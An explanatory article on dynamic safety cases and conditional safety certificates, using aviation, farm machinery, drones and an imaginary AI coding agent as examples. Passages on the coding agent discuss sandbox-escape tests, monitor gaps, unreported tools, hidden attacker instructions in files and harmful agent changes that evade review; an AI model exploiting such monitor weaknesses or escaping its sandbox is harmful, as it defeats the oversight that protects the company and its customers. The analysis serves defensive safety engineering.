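# Safety arguments that update themselves while an AI system is in operation

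## What a safety argument is and why it goes out of date

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases, as do developers of self-driving cars, usually because a regulator or a board must decide whether the system may go into service. The developer writes the case, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and the decision-maker weighs the result. Researchers, governments and AI companies are now adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

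Most safety cases describe a system as it stood on the day of the decision. In a dynamic safety case, people or software re-evaluate or revise the case using evidence from the system in operation. Engineers have developed the idea mainly for aircraft, vehicles and robots. It is harder to apply to frontier AI because the models, their tools and their users all keep changing after release.

### The parts of a safety case

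Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace safety cases to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that a company could follow every design rule without ever thoroughly assessing whether its own plant was safe. A safety case makes the developer responsible for showing that the system is safe. The system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, and the argument has to be about an outcome ("the system is safe enough") rather than a process ("we tested it with the best available techniques"). Under the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, the case must also be compelling, comprehensible and valid for one application in one environment. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted the standard's definition for its own work.

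Suppose a software company wants an AI coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs programs by itself, to fix bugs in its internal code. The company rents the model from an outside provider. A very small safety case for this imaginary agent might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent is safe enough to fix bugs in the company's internal code. |
| Sub-claim 1 | The agent cannot reach the live systems that customers use. |
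| Sub-claim 2 | Human reviewers and a monitor catch harmful code changes before anyone puts them into the product. |
| Evidence for sub-claim 1 | In a security test, the agent had instructions to escape from its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and failed every time. |
| Evidence for sub-claim 2 | Engineers planted 200 harmful changes; the reviewers and the monitor caught 196. |
| Context | Only the company's engineers use the agent. It has a file editor and a test runner, and no internet access. |
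| Assumption | The provider keeps serving the model version that the company tested. |
| Defeater | People wrote the planted changes. Harmful changes by the agent itself might look different and be harder to spot. |

A claim is a statement that must be true for the conclusion to hold. A monitor is software, sometimes itself an AI model, that observes a system and reports whether some condition holds. The context row records the operating context, meaning the users, tasks, tools, permissions and surroundings for which the company argued that the system was safe. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. The defeater in the table is a reason to doubt the inference drawn from the count of 196, not the count itself. Defeaters matter because evidence almost never proves a claim outright. Buhl and colleagues note in a footnote that evidence gives some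 reason for belief, which a defeater may override.

Engineers usually draw such arguments in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) shows the argument as a tree of labelled nodes. Claims are "goals", the step that breaks a goal into smaller ones is a "strategy", and a piece of evidence is a "solution". Side nodes hold context, assumptions and justifications. A diagram in Habli's slide presentation *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* includes a goal about the safety properties of some software, a strategy of appealing to mathematical proof, and a solution node for the proof results. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the community standard for GSN, now in its third version.

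Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has fewer kinds of node. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. An argument in CAE is therefore a single link, such as the reason why 196 catches out of 200 should support sub-claim 2. Buhl and colleagues follow GSN and use "argument" in its everyday sense, for the whole hierarchy of claims.

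Safety cases are used across many industries, but it is uncertain whether they make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work and that there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics say that adequate cases are so hard to write and review that the documents can give false reassurance.

### Why a case written at release stops holding

Habli's slides include a list, taken from another source, of what a safety argument typically depends on: a particular design, a particular configuration and environment, a list of hazards, a claim that the list is sufficient, an estimate of the risk from each hazard, claims that the chosen protections work, and a claim that the protections left out were not reasonably practicable. All of these can change, and often do. The slides also show pages from a Boeing 757 quick-reference handbook beside the same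 pages annotated by pilots. The way the aircraft was operated no longer matched the official document, and a reader of the unannotated copy would not have known.

Safety arguments for AI systems also go out of date for reasons specific to AI. The first reason Lee and colleagues give, in their review of 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments, is the way developers make the models. Developers train a language model on a low-level objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, rather than writing it line by line to a specification. They find out what it can do afterwards, partly after release. In the coding-agent case, an engineer might write better instructions for the agent in June, and an agent that failed every escape attempt in March might now succeed. The March test was sound, but it measured only what the agent could do with the March instructions.

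The company also does not control the model. Lee and colleagues point out that owners of AI applications often depend on proprietary models from third parties, who may change them without notice. When that happens to the coding agent, the assumption in the table is false, and the security test becomes evidence about a model that the company no longer runs. (The planted-changes trial partly survives, since it tested the reviewers and the monitor. If the monitor is an AI model from the same provider, not even that is safe.)

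Other changes come from inside the company and look like ordinary product decisions. Someone gives the agent internet access so that it can read documentation. Someone else opens it to contractors, who paste in code from their other clients. Lee and colleagues stress that a model's behaviour depends so tightly on prompts, connected tools, document search and users' habits that nobody can assess its safety apart from them. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, from the older engineering literature, warns that a small shift in an operator's role or behaviour can seem innocuous and still significantly affect the argument. It also describes safety arguments as a web of dependencies, so a change may affect more claims than the first one found. Internet access, for example, contradicts the context row and plainly threatens sub-claim 1. Less visibly, it also weakens sub-claim 2, because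 the agent may now copy code from a page that an attacker wrote, and the engineers planted no changes of that sort.

The usual contrast with AI is aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze after certification. The same inputs then give the same outputs, and the safety justification is largely settled until the next design change. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional safety cases already dealt with uncertainty, including probabilities, human operators and drift in operation. In their view, AI differs in where the uncertainty lies and when it arises, with much of it arising after approval.

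Freezing the software doesn't stop its environment from changing, though. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes a Boeing 777 whose autopilot sent it through a series of violent excursions near Perth, Australia, on 1 August 2005. A unit that supplied motion data had restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, but the restart procedure assumed at most one faulty accelerometer. Nobody had altered the certified software. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, expected violated assumptions of this kind to be the main source of failure in certified software, some through oversight and some because the environment changes while the software stays the same. Aviation's freeze therefore protects a safety argument against changes to the software but not changes in the environment, and an AI system in open-ended use is exposed to both.

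A developer can partly remedy this by writing the expiry conditions into the case. Buhl and colleagues want the case's scope to list which changes to the system or its deployment the argument already covers and which require an update. Their sketch of a case for a frontier model includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus a margin for further training. Once the model has used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case. This is sensible, but the difficulty then lies in measuring how much of the buffer remains.

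### From runtime certification to dynamic safety cases

The idea that part of the approval could happen while the system runs predates language models. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) proposed it for software that assembles or adapts itself late, and the 2008 paper worked out the framework. Traditional certification requires the software, its surroundings and all the supporting documents to be in finished form, but a system that changes its own configuration in flight has no finished form.

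Rushby's proposal was to write the safety argument so that its assumptions are explicit, ideally as a theorem:

$$A_1, \ldots, A_n, S \vdash R$$

Here $S$ is the system, $R$ is the safety requirement, and $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the assumptions under which $S$ provably satisfies $R$. Listing the assumptions lets engineers ask what would make each one false and what would follow if it were. For some assumptions, they can also build a monitor that checks them during operation. Any such measurement or check that the argument uses is runtime evidence. For the coding agent, software can confirm within seconds that network access is off. Confirming that the provider still serves the same model is harder, because the provider might change the model without changing its version label. No monitor can directly check an assumption that the planted changes resemble the agent's own. Rushby acknowledged a similar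 limit with the Boeing 777, where nobody could have directly monitored the assumption about faulty components because it is not always feasible to detect them.

Rushby described the main novelty as using the safety argument to decide what to monitor. The reason came from an incident on 8 February 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe with plenty of fuel in other tanks. Both of the computers that managed the fuel pumps had known faults, and the one the system rated healthier could not transmit its commands. Checking the computers against their detailed requirements would not have revealed the problem, because the requirements themselves were wrong. A check tied more directly to the aircraft's safety, such as whether the pumps had activated in the past hour, could have raised the alarm.

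Rushby did not want runtime checks to replace analysis before deployment, and described certification as "ultimately a human judgement". A violated assumption does not necessarily mean imminent danger, because it may not matter to what the system is doing at the time. The appropriate response could range from a log entry to an immediate recovery action.

Researchers on self-adaptive software, which modifies its own behaviour while running, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, add an argument for checking at runtime. Many quantities that are not yet fixed during development have definite values once the system runs, so there are far fewer combinations to examine, and some analyses that were infeasible before become possible.

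The term "dynamic safety case" comes from *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015), a four-page paper with an example from aviation. Its stated goal was proactive safety management, which means acting on warning signs before an accident. Habli's slides, which draw on the paper, give four principles. Continuity means that safety is a matter of continuing operation. Proactivity means that the case should deal with precursors of hazardous behaviour as well as faults and failures. Computability means that software should be able to use operating data to work out the current confidence, which is how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Updatability means that the argument may stay unfinished, because the system is still evolving, provided that it is well formed and its open tasks are visible.

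The lifecycle has four activities. Engineers identify the sources of uncertainty in the case and tie each to something measurable. They monitor those quantities, analyse the data by checking it against thresholds and revising confidence in the affected claims, and respond by changing the system, the argument or both. Update rules, written in advance, connect the analysis to the response. Habli gives two examples. If air traffic density exceeds the level that the argument assumed, software deletes the parts of the argument that relied on the assumption. If confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence behind it. Habli acknowledges in the slides that it was not yet clear how to choose which uncertainties deserve attention, or whether restructuring an argument needs a theory that nobody had written.

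### Three meanings of "updating"

Those two sample rules do different things, and writers on dynamic safety cases use "updating" for both, as well as for a third operation. How much of the work can be left to software depends on which operation is meant.

Sometimes updating the argument means switching between variants that an assessor approved in advance. Engineers write several guarantees, each with its own conditions, and during operation software selects one whose conditions currently hold. Conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), which are pre-approved and machine-readable, work this way. The coding agent might have permission to edit files while its monitor is running, but only to read them when the monitor is down. No human has to be present at the switch, because an assessor has already approved both variants. However, this method covers only the situations that engineers foresaw.

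Updating can also mean changing a confidence value while leaving every claim in place. If the coding agent's reviewers and monitor caught 98% of planted changes in the trial, but an audit finds that they missed 5 of the first 40 harmful changes in real use, confidence in sub-claim 2 should drop. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, connect such measurements to the case through its risk assessment model. Other researchers attach safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds, to individual claims. Software can do the arithmetic unattended, but people have to choose the formula and the threshold. They also have to decide, in advance or at the time, what happens when the value falls too low.

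The most demanding sense of updating is changing the argument itself, including its claims, its reasoning or the evidence it accepts. For a traditional safety case this should be rare. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a talk to certification specialists, described the traditional view that if operation forces a change to the argument, the argument was invalid to begin with. But software can make some of these changes. Habli's traffic rule deletes a branch of the argument. *Architecting Trustworthy Self-adaptive Systems* (2019) presents ENTRUST, a method for self-adaptive systems that issues a new version of the assurance case with every reconfiguration, combining evidence from development with new verification at runtime.

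Both depend on preparation that has rarely been done for frontier AI. ENTRUST uses model checkers, programs that search a mathematical model of a system for violations of a stated property, and nobody has such a model for the full behaviour of a large language model. Deleting a branch is easy to automate, but deciding whether the remaining branches still support the top claim requires the same judgement the original reviewers made. If the coding agent gains internet access, sub-claim 1 needs a new justification, which a rule written before the change is unlikely to contain. A human has to supply or at least approve it.

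Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers of frontier AI update their safety cases after deployment, at regular intervals, in response to triggers such as a new jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), or both. But they list "when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment" among the questions that still need technical and policy research, and suggest looking for lessons in the software and autonomous-vehicle industries.

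## Certificates whose guarantees depend on conditions checked in operation

Switching between variants that an assessor has already approved leaves less to software than any other way of updating a safety argument. Schneider and Trapp, of the German software-engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, described how to do this in a 2013 journal article. They considered machines from different manufacturers that connect to each other in the field. Each manufacturer can assess its own machine, but nobody can assess every combination in advance. With conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), the machines can check each combination when it forms.

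### How a ConSert works

Engineers start with an ordinary safety case and find where its argument depends on facts that nobody can establish until the system is running. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, the introduction to an online handbook for practitioners, explains how to build a certificate from this argument. The top-level goal becomes a guarantee, a safety property that the system offers to others. Where the argument relies on another system, the engineers write a demand, which the other system's guarantee must meet. Anything else that can only be settled in operation becomes runtime evidence, a check with a yes-or-no answer. Many of these checks read sensors, but some are manual, such as a safety engineer's approval of an installation. AND and OR gates combine the demands and checks as the original argument did.

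Each guarantee is thus a Boolean function, a rule that turns true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output:

$$g_i = f_i(d_1, \ldots, d_m, r_1, \ldots, r_n)$$

Here $g_i$ is the $i$-th strongest guarantee, $d_1$ to $d_m$ are the demands, and $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the items of runtime evidence. If several guarantees hold at once, the system adopts the strongest. The weakest guarantee can have no conditions, so that at least one always holds, even if it only allows the system to stop.

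Safety experts or an authorised body must approve these certificates before the system goes into service. *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) points out that they have more to assess than with an ordinary certificate, because they must evaluate every variant. They must also assess the runtime checks. Each check is itself a safety measure, so it must meet the same integrity level (the degree of rigour that a safety standard requires) as the guarantee it supports.

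When two systems connect, software compares their certificates. A demand and a guarantee match only if they concern the same type of service and their values fit. For example, a demand for a signal delay of at most 5 milliseconds rules out a partner that guarantees only 20 milliseconds. If the certificates match, a small monitor program on each system re-evaluates the conditions throughout operation. The evaluation starts with the systems that depend on no others and works up to the application in charge. Fraunhofer IESE's tools generate the monitor from the certificate. The monitor has about 150 lines of fixed code plus ten for each element, few enough for a person to review.

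The generated code treats an unknown reading as false. Since a ConSert has only AND and OR gates, changing an input from true to false can never make a failed guarantee succeed. A missing reading can therefore reduce what the system may do but never extend it. A voting filter makes the monitor slightly less cautious. The monitor keeps the last few readings of each condition and uses the majority value, which stops one faulty reading from halting the machine but also delays the response to a real failure.

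### The tractor and the baler

The standard example is Tractor Implement Management (TIM), in which the machine that a tractor pulls takes control of the tractor. A round baler, which rolls cut hay into bales, can set the tractor's speed and steer it along the row of cut crop, then stop it to eject a finished bale. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues explain in *Digital Dependability Identities* (2021, first published 2015) that the TIM products then on sale worked only for particular pairs of tractor and implement that the manufacturers had analysed together.

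The example takes the point of view of the baler's manufacturer and assumes that, by agreement within the industry, whoever makes the controlling application is responsible for the safety of the whole combination. One hazard is that a stationary tractor starts moving by itself. This could kill a bystander, who would have no way to control it, so the required integrity level depends on how often bystanders are around. Near housing, the analysis assumes that they are exposed for 1% to 10% of operating time, and the farm-machinery standard then requires agricultural performance level (AgPL) d. Elsewhere the figure is 0.1% to 1%, and the less strict AgPL c is enough. In simplified form, this gives three guarantees:

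| Guarantee | What the baler may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. High integrity | Full automation anywhere | The tractor guarantees protection against self-acceleration at AgPL d. |
| 2. Medium integrity | Full automation in certain areas only | The tractor guarantees the same protection at AgPL c, and GPS and an annotated map place it away from housing. |
| 3. Default | Very limited operation, with no automated steering and no acceleration from standstill | None |

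Suppose a farmer couples the baler to a tractor that guarantees only AgPL c. In a remote field the map check returns true, so the second guarantee holds and the farmer can hand over control. If the tractor approaches a row of houses or loses the GPS signal, the check no longer returns true and only the default guarantee holds. Schneider and colleagues assume that the position check is itself safe. That is a large assumption, because a map that omits a new playground would let the machine run at the lower level beside it.

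The tractor can have its own certificate. In Trapp's version, the tractor's software gives an implement access to the accelerator only if the implement guarantees that its commands will stay within 0.5 m/s² of the intended acceleration. Software can easily compare the implement's guarantee with this limit because farm machinery already has ISOBUS, a shared standard for the services that tractors and implements exchange. Engineers only have to add the ways each service can fail.

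### Digital Dependability Identities and the drone trials

A ConSert contains the conclusions of a safety argument and the conditions under which they hold, but little of the reasoning. Schneider and colleagues therefore propose a wider model, the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI). It holds the safety and other dependability requirements for a component, the argument that the component meets them, and the analyses behind the argument, all in a form that software can process. The manufacturer issues the DDI with the component and maintains it throughout the component's life. They describe ConSerts as an "embryonic" version of the DDI.

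Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, apply it to two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the first and software controls the speed of the second. The smallest safe gap between them is

$$d = \left[\, v_F\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + a\rho)^2}{2b_F} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_L} \,\right]_+$$

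where $v_F$ and $v_L$ are the speeds of the follower and the leader, $\rho$ is the follower's reaction time, $a$ is the most it could accelerate during that time, $b_F$ is the weakest braking to expect from the follower, and $b_L$ is the hardest braking to expect from the leader. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. To take some invented numbers, let both trucks travel at 22 m/s (about 80 km/h), with $a = 1$, $b_F = 5$ and $b_L = 6$ m/s². If the follower reacts in 0.2 seconds, the safe gap is just over 13 metres. If bad weather disrupts the radio link and the reaction time rises to 1 second, it is just over 35 metres. A fixed certificate would have to insist on the longer gap all the time and lose much of the fuel saving. A ConSert can allow the shorter gap for as long as a check on the link succeeds. The full argument, including the hazard analysis, stays in a design-time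 DDI, and only the approved guarantees, demands and checks travel with the truck in a reduced runtime DDI.

The EU-funded SESAME project later developed Executable Digital Dependability Identities, which add components for monitoring, diagnosis and response. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists five planned industrial applications in fields such as healthcare and farming. Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations*, tested the technology on three search-and-rescue drones, in simulation and in the field. Each drone's ConSert combined the estimated reliability of its propulsion, communications and power supply with the accuracy of its position. Depending on the result, the drone could continue its mission, hold its position, return to base or make an emergency landing. A separate certificate for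 the whole mission determined whether the remaining drones could take over that drone's tasks.

In one scenario, a drone's battery overheated and its charge fell from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds. Without the SESAME technology, the drone went back to base for a new battery, which took an estimated 60 seconds. With it, the drone carried on and completed the mission at about 510 seconds. Availability was about 91% with SESAME and 80% without it. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as an improvement in safety, but they measured how much work the drone did rather than how much harm it avoided. The drone was allowed to keep flying until its estimated probability of failure reached 90%, which is startlingly high for something that flies over people. A ConSert enforces whatever threshold its engineers choose, even if the threshold is a bad one.

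A second scenario provides stronger evidence about safety. The researchers sent a drone false messages that pushed it off its route. The security component detected the attack, and the ConSerts activated a fallback in which a nearby drone helped locate the attacked drone, which then landed safely without GPS. This was a success, but only in a single scenario and against a type of attack that the engineers had prepared for.

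### A certificate for the coding agent

The imaginary coding agent from the previous section could have a certificate of the same kind. This one is an illustration, much simpler than a real certificate would be. It has three conditions:

- $V$ (version): the provider guarantees that it is serving the model version that the company tested. This is a demand, because it concerns another organisation's system.
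- $T$ (tools): the agent's tools and network permissions match the approved list. This is runtime evidence.
- $M$ (monitor): the monitor is running and has just flagged a harmful test sample. This is also runtime evidence.

The strongest guarantee, $g_1$, is full autonomy. The agent may edit files and run tests without asking, although human reviewers still check its changes before they go into the product. The next, $g_2$, is read-only access, which lets the agent read code and suggest fixes. The weakest, $g_3$, is shutdown. With $\land$ for "and" and $\lor$ for "or", the rules are:

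$$g_1 = V \land T \land M \qquad g_2 = T \land (V \lor M) \qquad g_3 = \text{true}$$

Read-only access depends on $T$ because an unapproved tool might change files or send code out of the company. It also requires either the tested model or a working monitor for some protection against harmful suggestions, though an assessor might well want both.

| Version approved ($V$) | Tools approved ($T$) | Monitor healthy ($M$) | Strongest guarantee |
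|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Full autonomy |
| Yes | Yes | No | Read-only |
| No | Yes | Yes | Read-only |
| No | Yes | No | Shutdown |
| Yes | No | Yes | Shutdown |
| Yes | No | No | Shutdown |
| No | No | Yes | Shutdown |
| No | No | No | Shutdown |

Suppose software tests the monitor every ten seconds and sets $M$ to the majority of the last three results. At 14:00:05, while the agent is fixing a bug, the monitor crashes. The test at 14:00:10 gets no reply, which counts as false, but $M$ stays true because the two earlier results were true. The test at 14:00:20 also fails, so $M$ becomes false and the guarantee for full autonomy no longer holds. $V$ and $T$ are still true, so the system switches to read-only access. The permission software withdraws the agent's right to edit, and an engineer receives the unfinished changes to inspect.

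But the agent had full autonomy and no monitor for 15 seconds, which is long enough for a language model to write a lot of code. It would be better to reduce the agent's permissions after one failed test and restore them only after several successful ones. The permission software also has to run somewhere the agent cannot edit.

The tool check has a less obvious weakness. If software builds its list of tools from those that have reported themselves, a tool that never reports itself can't fail the check. *Omission-Safe Conditional Contracts for Evidence-Closed CI Qualification* (2026) addresses a similar problem in continuous integration, the automated building and testing of software. It keeps the set of requirements independent of the observations, so a missing result cannot remove the requirement it was supposed to satisfy. For the coding agent, this means taking the expected tools from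 the approved configuration and comparing them with everything the sandbox actually lets through.

### The problem of listing conditions in advance

Trapp says that certificates of this kind can handle only "known unknowns", situations that engineers anticipated without knowing which of them would occur. More flexible systems could in principle repeat their own tests after a change, redo their safety analysis or even look for new hazards. Trapp expected regulators to be less willing to accept methods that moved more judgement into software, although this estimate was not based on practical experience. *DEIS* (2021), a paper from the project that developed DDIs, describes this last step, a system looking for new hazards, as "hardly conceivable" at present.

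Even the foreseen situations multiply quickly, from 8 combinations with three conditions to more than a million with 20. An assessor can check the coding agent's table line by line, but would have to rely on the logic of the gates for a much larger certificate.

Yes-or-no conditions also force engineers to choose cut-offs. They can make these less abrupt by writing several guarantees, as Fraunhofer IESE does for a robot arm that works beside people. A laser scanner monitors the floor, and a larger monitored zone means a person takes longer to reach the robot. At an assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second, an extra 0.8 metres adds half a second. A faster arm takes longer to stop, so each speed setting requires its own minimum time. This works because a known formula relates distance, speed and stopping time. No such formula shows how much autonomy a coding agent should lose when its monitor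 catches 93% of test samples instead of 98%. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, suggest that later certificates might calculate with probabilities, which would bring them closer to methods that express confidence as a number.

A more serious limit is that a ConSert inherits every mistake in the argument behind it. Reich and colleagues stress that the method relies on solid safety engineering at design time and leaves only the minimum to be done in operation. For example, the first row of the coding agent's table relies partly on the trial with planted changes. If the agent's own harmful changes are harder to spot than the planted ones, the guarantee can be false even when all three conditions are met.

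In 2024, Schneider and colleagues advised engineers working on systems that contain machine learning to assign responsibility for safety to other components, because engineers lack strong evidence that a learned model will always work as intended. The coding agent's certificate partly follows this advice, since its conditions concern the version, the tools and the monitor rather than the model's judgement. But if the monitor is itself a language model, part of the responsibility for safety still rests on machine learning.

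The operating context is harder still to express as conditions. Engineers can describe much of a vehicle's context in terms of roads, weather and light. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) presents a prototype that stores such a description as an ontology, a structured vocabulary that software can query during operation. However, a coding agent's context includes the meaning of everything it reads. A condition such as "no file contains instructions from an attacker" is easy to write, but no sensor measures whether it holds.

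*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes an attempt to certify the output of language models. One of its certificates comes with a machine-checked proof that a system releases a claim only when the weight of evidence against it is below a threshold. The proof assumes that other components have correctly divided the text into claims and correctly judged what supports or refutes each one, and that judgement is most of the difficulty in certifying a language model's output.

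Someone defending ConSerts could reply that engineers don't need to foresee every situation, because anything unfamiliar can default to the weakest guarantee. This is a good reply as long as the weakest guarantee is itself safe. Stopping a coding agent in a sandbox harms nobody. A drone cannot simply switch off in mid-air, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records might do more damage than one that finishes. The reply also assumes that the unfamiliar situation changes the result of at least one check. Here is how the illustrative certificate responds to five changes, none of which its engineers specifically planned for:

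| Change | Failed check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone connects a new database tool. | $T$ | Shutdown |
| An update makes the monitor miss its test samples. | $M$ | Read-only |
| The provider alters the model but keeps the version label. | None | Full autonomy |
| Contractors start to paste in their clients' code. | None | Full autonomy |
| An attacker hides instructions in a file that the agent reads. | None | Full autonomy |

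The defence succeeds in the first two cases. Nobody had to imagine that particular database tool, because the certificate approves a list of tools and rejects everything else. In the other three cases the fallback never starts, however safe it may be. (A monitor that still flags the test samples but has become worse at catching real attacks would have the same effect.)

Stricter conditions would help with some of these. If the certificate required every user to be on a list of approved engineers, contractors would fail the check even if nobody had thought of them. The provider could also supply a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes whenever the model does, and the company's software could compare it with the approved one. The company would still have to trust the provider to report the fingerprint honestly. Software from different companies would also need a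 shared standard to match such guarantees, like ISOBUS for tractors.

The hidden instructions are the hardest case because the file may have an approved format and come from an approved engineer who copied it without noticing them. Detecting them requires interpreting the text. A second AI model could read each file first, but it would miss some attacks, and the certificate would record each miss as a successful check.

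## Arguments that software fills in or revises during operation

A ConSert includes the conclusions of a safety argument for use during operation, but omits most of the reasoning. Some engineers instead keep the whole argument in a form that software can read, so that software can recheck or even complete it when something changes.

### Linking claims to files and live data

Most safety cases cite each piece of evidence only by document name, so a person has to open the document to check whether it still supports the claim. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) replaces the name with a record that software can use. The record gives the file's location and format and contains a short program, the validation rule, that returns true or false.

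One of their examples is the power supply for a sensor on an underwater robot. A spreadsheet lists how often each component fails and how much of that failure rate would violate a safety goal with no safeguard to catch it. The rule requires

$$1 - \frac{\text{uncovered failure rate}}{\text{total failure rate of safety-related components}} > 0.9$$

For the example components, 8.5 of the 129 failures per billion hours are uncovered, which gives 93%, and the rule returns true. If an engineer then chooses a cheaper microcontroller whose error correction catches 90% of memory faults instead of 99%, the uncovered rate rises to 17.5, the result falls to 86%, and the rule returns false. The tool marks the evidence as failed, and engineers can follow the links upwards to every claim that relied on it.

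ACCESS has seven steps. In the first five, engineers plan, write and refine the argument, link it to their design files and evaluate it. In the sixth, they choose which parts to make dynamic. Each of these parts needs a runtime model (a data structure that holds the latest readings), a data driver (code that copies readings into the model) and a validation rule. In the seventh, software runs the rules repeatedly, every 50 milliseconds in the prototype. The robot can read the results and stop if a claim has failed, but the checking software never takes control of the robot.

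The published example checks a claim that the obstacle sensor's readings are within range, such as distances of at most 50 metres and speeds of at most 5 metres per second. The claim would pass before the sensor had sent any data, because the runtime model starts with every reading at zero, which is within all the permitted ranges, and the check doesn't use the model's time stamp. In their slides, Denney and colleagues include a useful extra condition that a signal must have arrived in each of the last three time steps. This would detect a sensor that has stopped sending data, but not one that keeps sending the same old reading.

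Wei and colleagues tested the live checks only in simulation. To measure the work involved, they asked three engineers to develop the same power supply and its safety argument. The engineer who worked by hand took 505 minutes and could not do the last two steps. The engineer with general modelling tools took 262 minutes, and the one with the purpose-built tool took 87. Because only one person used each method, some of the difference may be due to the engineers rather than the methods. Speed in operation could also be a problem. Evaluating 109 model elements took 0.1 seconds, twice the 50-millisecond interval, and evaluating 5,689 took 4.1 seconds, so engineers would have to keep the dynamic part of a large argument small.

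Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, link a safety claim to a data stream, using the example of a fleet of NASA rovers that map their surroundings. A rover that misjudges its position may hit an obstacle. The argument relies on two safeguards against large position errors, and the engineers initially estimated that each would catch 99% of them. They write the safeguards as precise requirements, such as that if the quality of the position reading becomes critical, it must improve within 1 second. Software turns each requirement into a monitor on the rover, and operators at ground control see the results on their screens.

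A failed check also has to affect the claims above it. Denney and colleagues colour each claim green, orange or red and give rules for passing colours up the argument. A claim that needs all its sub-claims is green only when they are all green. Under the strict rule, one red sub-claim turns the parent red, while a permissive alternative turns the parent red only if no other sub-claim is green. The permissive rule would be a mistake for the imaginary coding agent, because the top claim would not turn red as long as the reviewers were doing well, even if the agent could reach the systems that customers use.

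### ENTRUST

ENTRUST automates more of the argument than ACCESS does. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues designed it for systems in which a controller monitors and reconfigures the rest of the system (*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, 2017). Before deployment, engineers model the controller and the system, leaving blanks for values they cannot yet know. They verify the controller with a model checker and fill in as much of a standard argument template as they can. They then build the controller and deploy the system.

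During operation, software fills the blanks in the model with measured values. PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities and averages, then works out which configurations meet the requirements. The controller applies the best one, and software puts PRISM's results into the slots in the argument. The software keeps every version of the argument, so an auditor can look up why the system was in a particular configuration. In a supervised system, a human operator can use the new version to decide whether to approve a major change.

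One case study is an underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the water, such as its salinity. For every 10 metres it travels, the vehicle must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. If the controller finds no suitable configuration within 2 seconds, the vehicle must stop. Engineers can prove in advance that the controller meets this last requirement, because the proof doesn't depend on the condition of the sensors. The slots for the other requirements stay empty until the vehicle is running.

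Suppose that sensors 2 and 3 are on, each taking four measurements a second, and the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 m/s. The sensors take about 29 measurements in the 3.6 or so seconds it needs to cover 10 metres. Sensor 3 then slows to one measurement a second, and the total drops to about 18, which is too few even if they are all accurate. The controller compares 147 configurations (seven combinations of sensors at 21 speeds), replaces sensor 3 with sensor 1 and increases the speed to 3.2 m/s. Calinescu and colleagues calculate that without these changes the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres.

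The other case study is a currency-trading system that uses six services, such as market data, from outside providers. When the reliability of one market-data provider fell from 97.6% to 90%, the controller switched to another that was 99.5% reliable. The system was then more reliable than it needed to be, so the controller also chose a faster but slightly less reliable provider for another service.

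| | Underwater vehicle | Currency trading |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller can change | Speed and active sensors | The provider of each service |
| Requirements rechecked in operation | At least 20 accurate measurements and at most 120 joules per 10 metres | At least 90% probability of completing the process, in at most 5 seconds |
| Fallback after 2 seconds | Stop | Place no order |
| Configurations compared | 147 | 64 |
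| Time for a recheck | Under 1.5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

Both systems were prototypes facing simulated faults. In 120 randomised runs with three to six sensors, the vehicle's controller found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise used the fallback. The trading system responded correctly to all six rounds of changes. Verifying each property of the controllers before deployment took less than 12 minutes on a laptop. These results are good evidence that the controllers work, but the evidence that the arguments are valid is weaker, because Calinescu and colleagues judged that themselves. They also assumed that the vehicle, the trading system and the requirements were correct.

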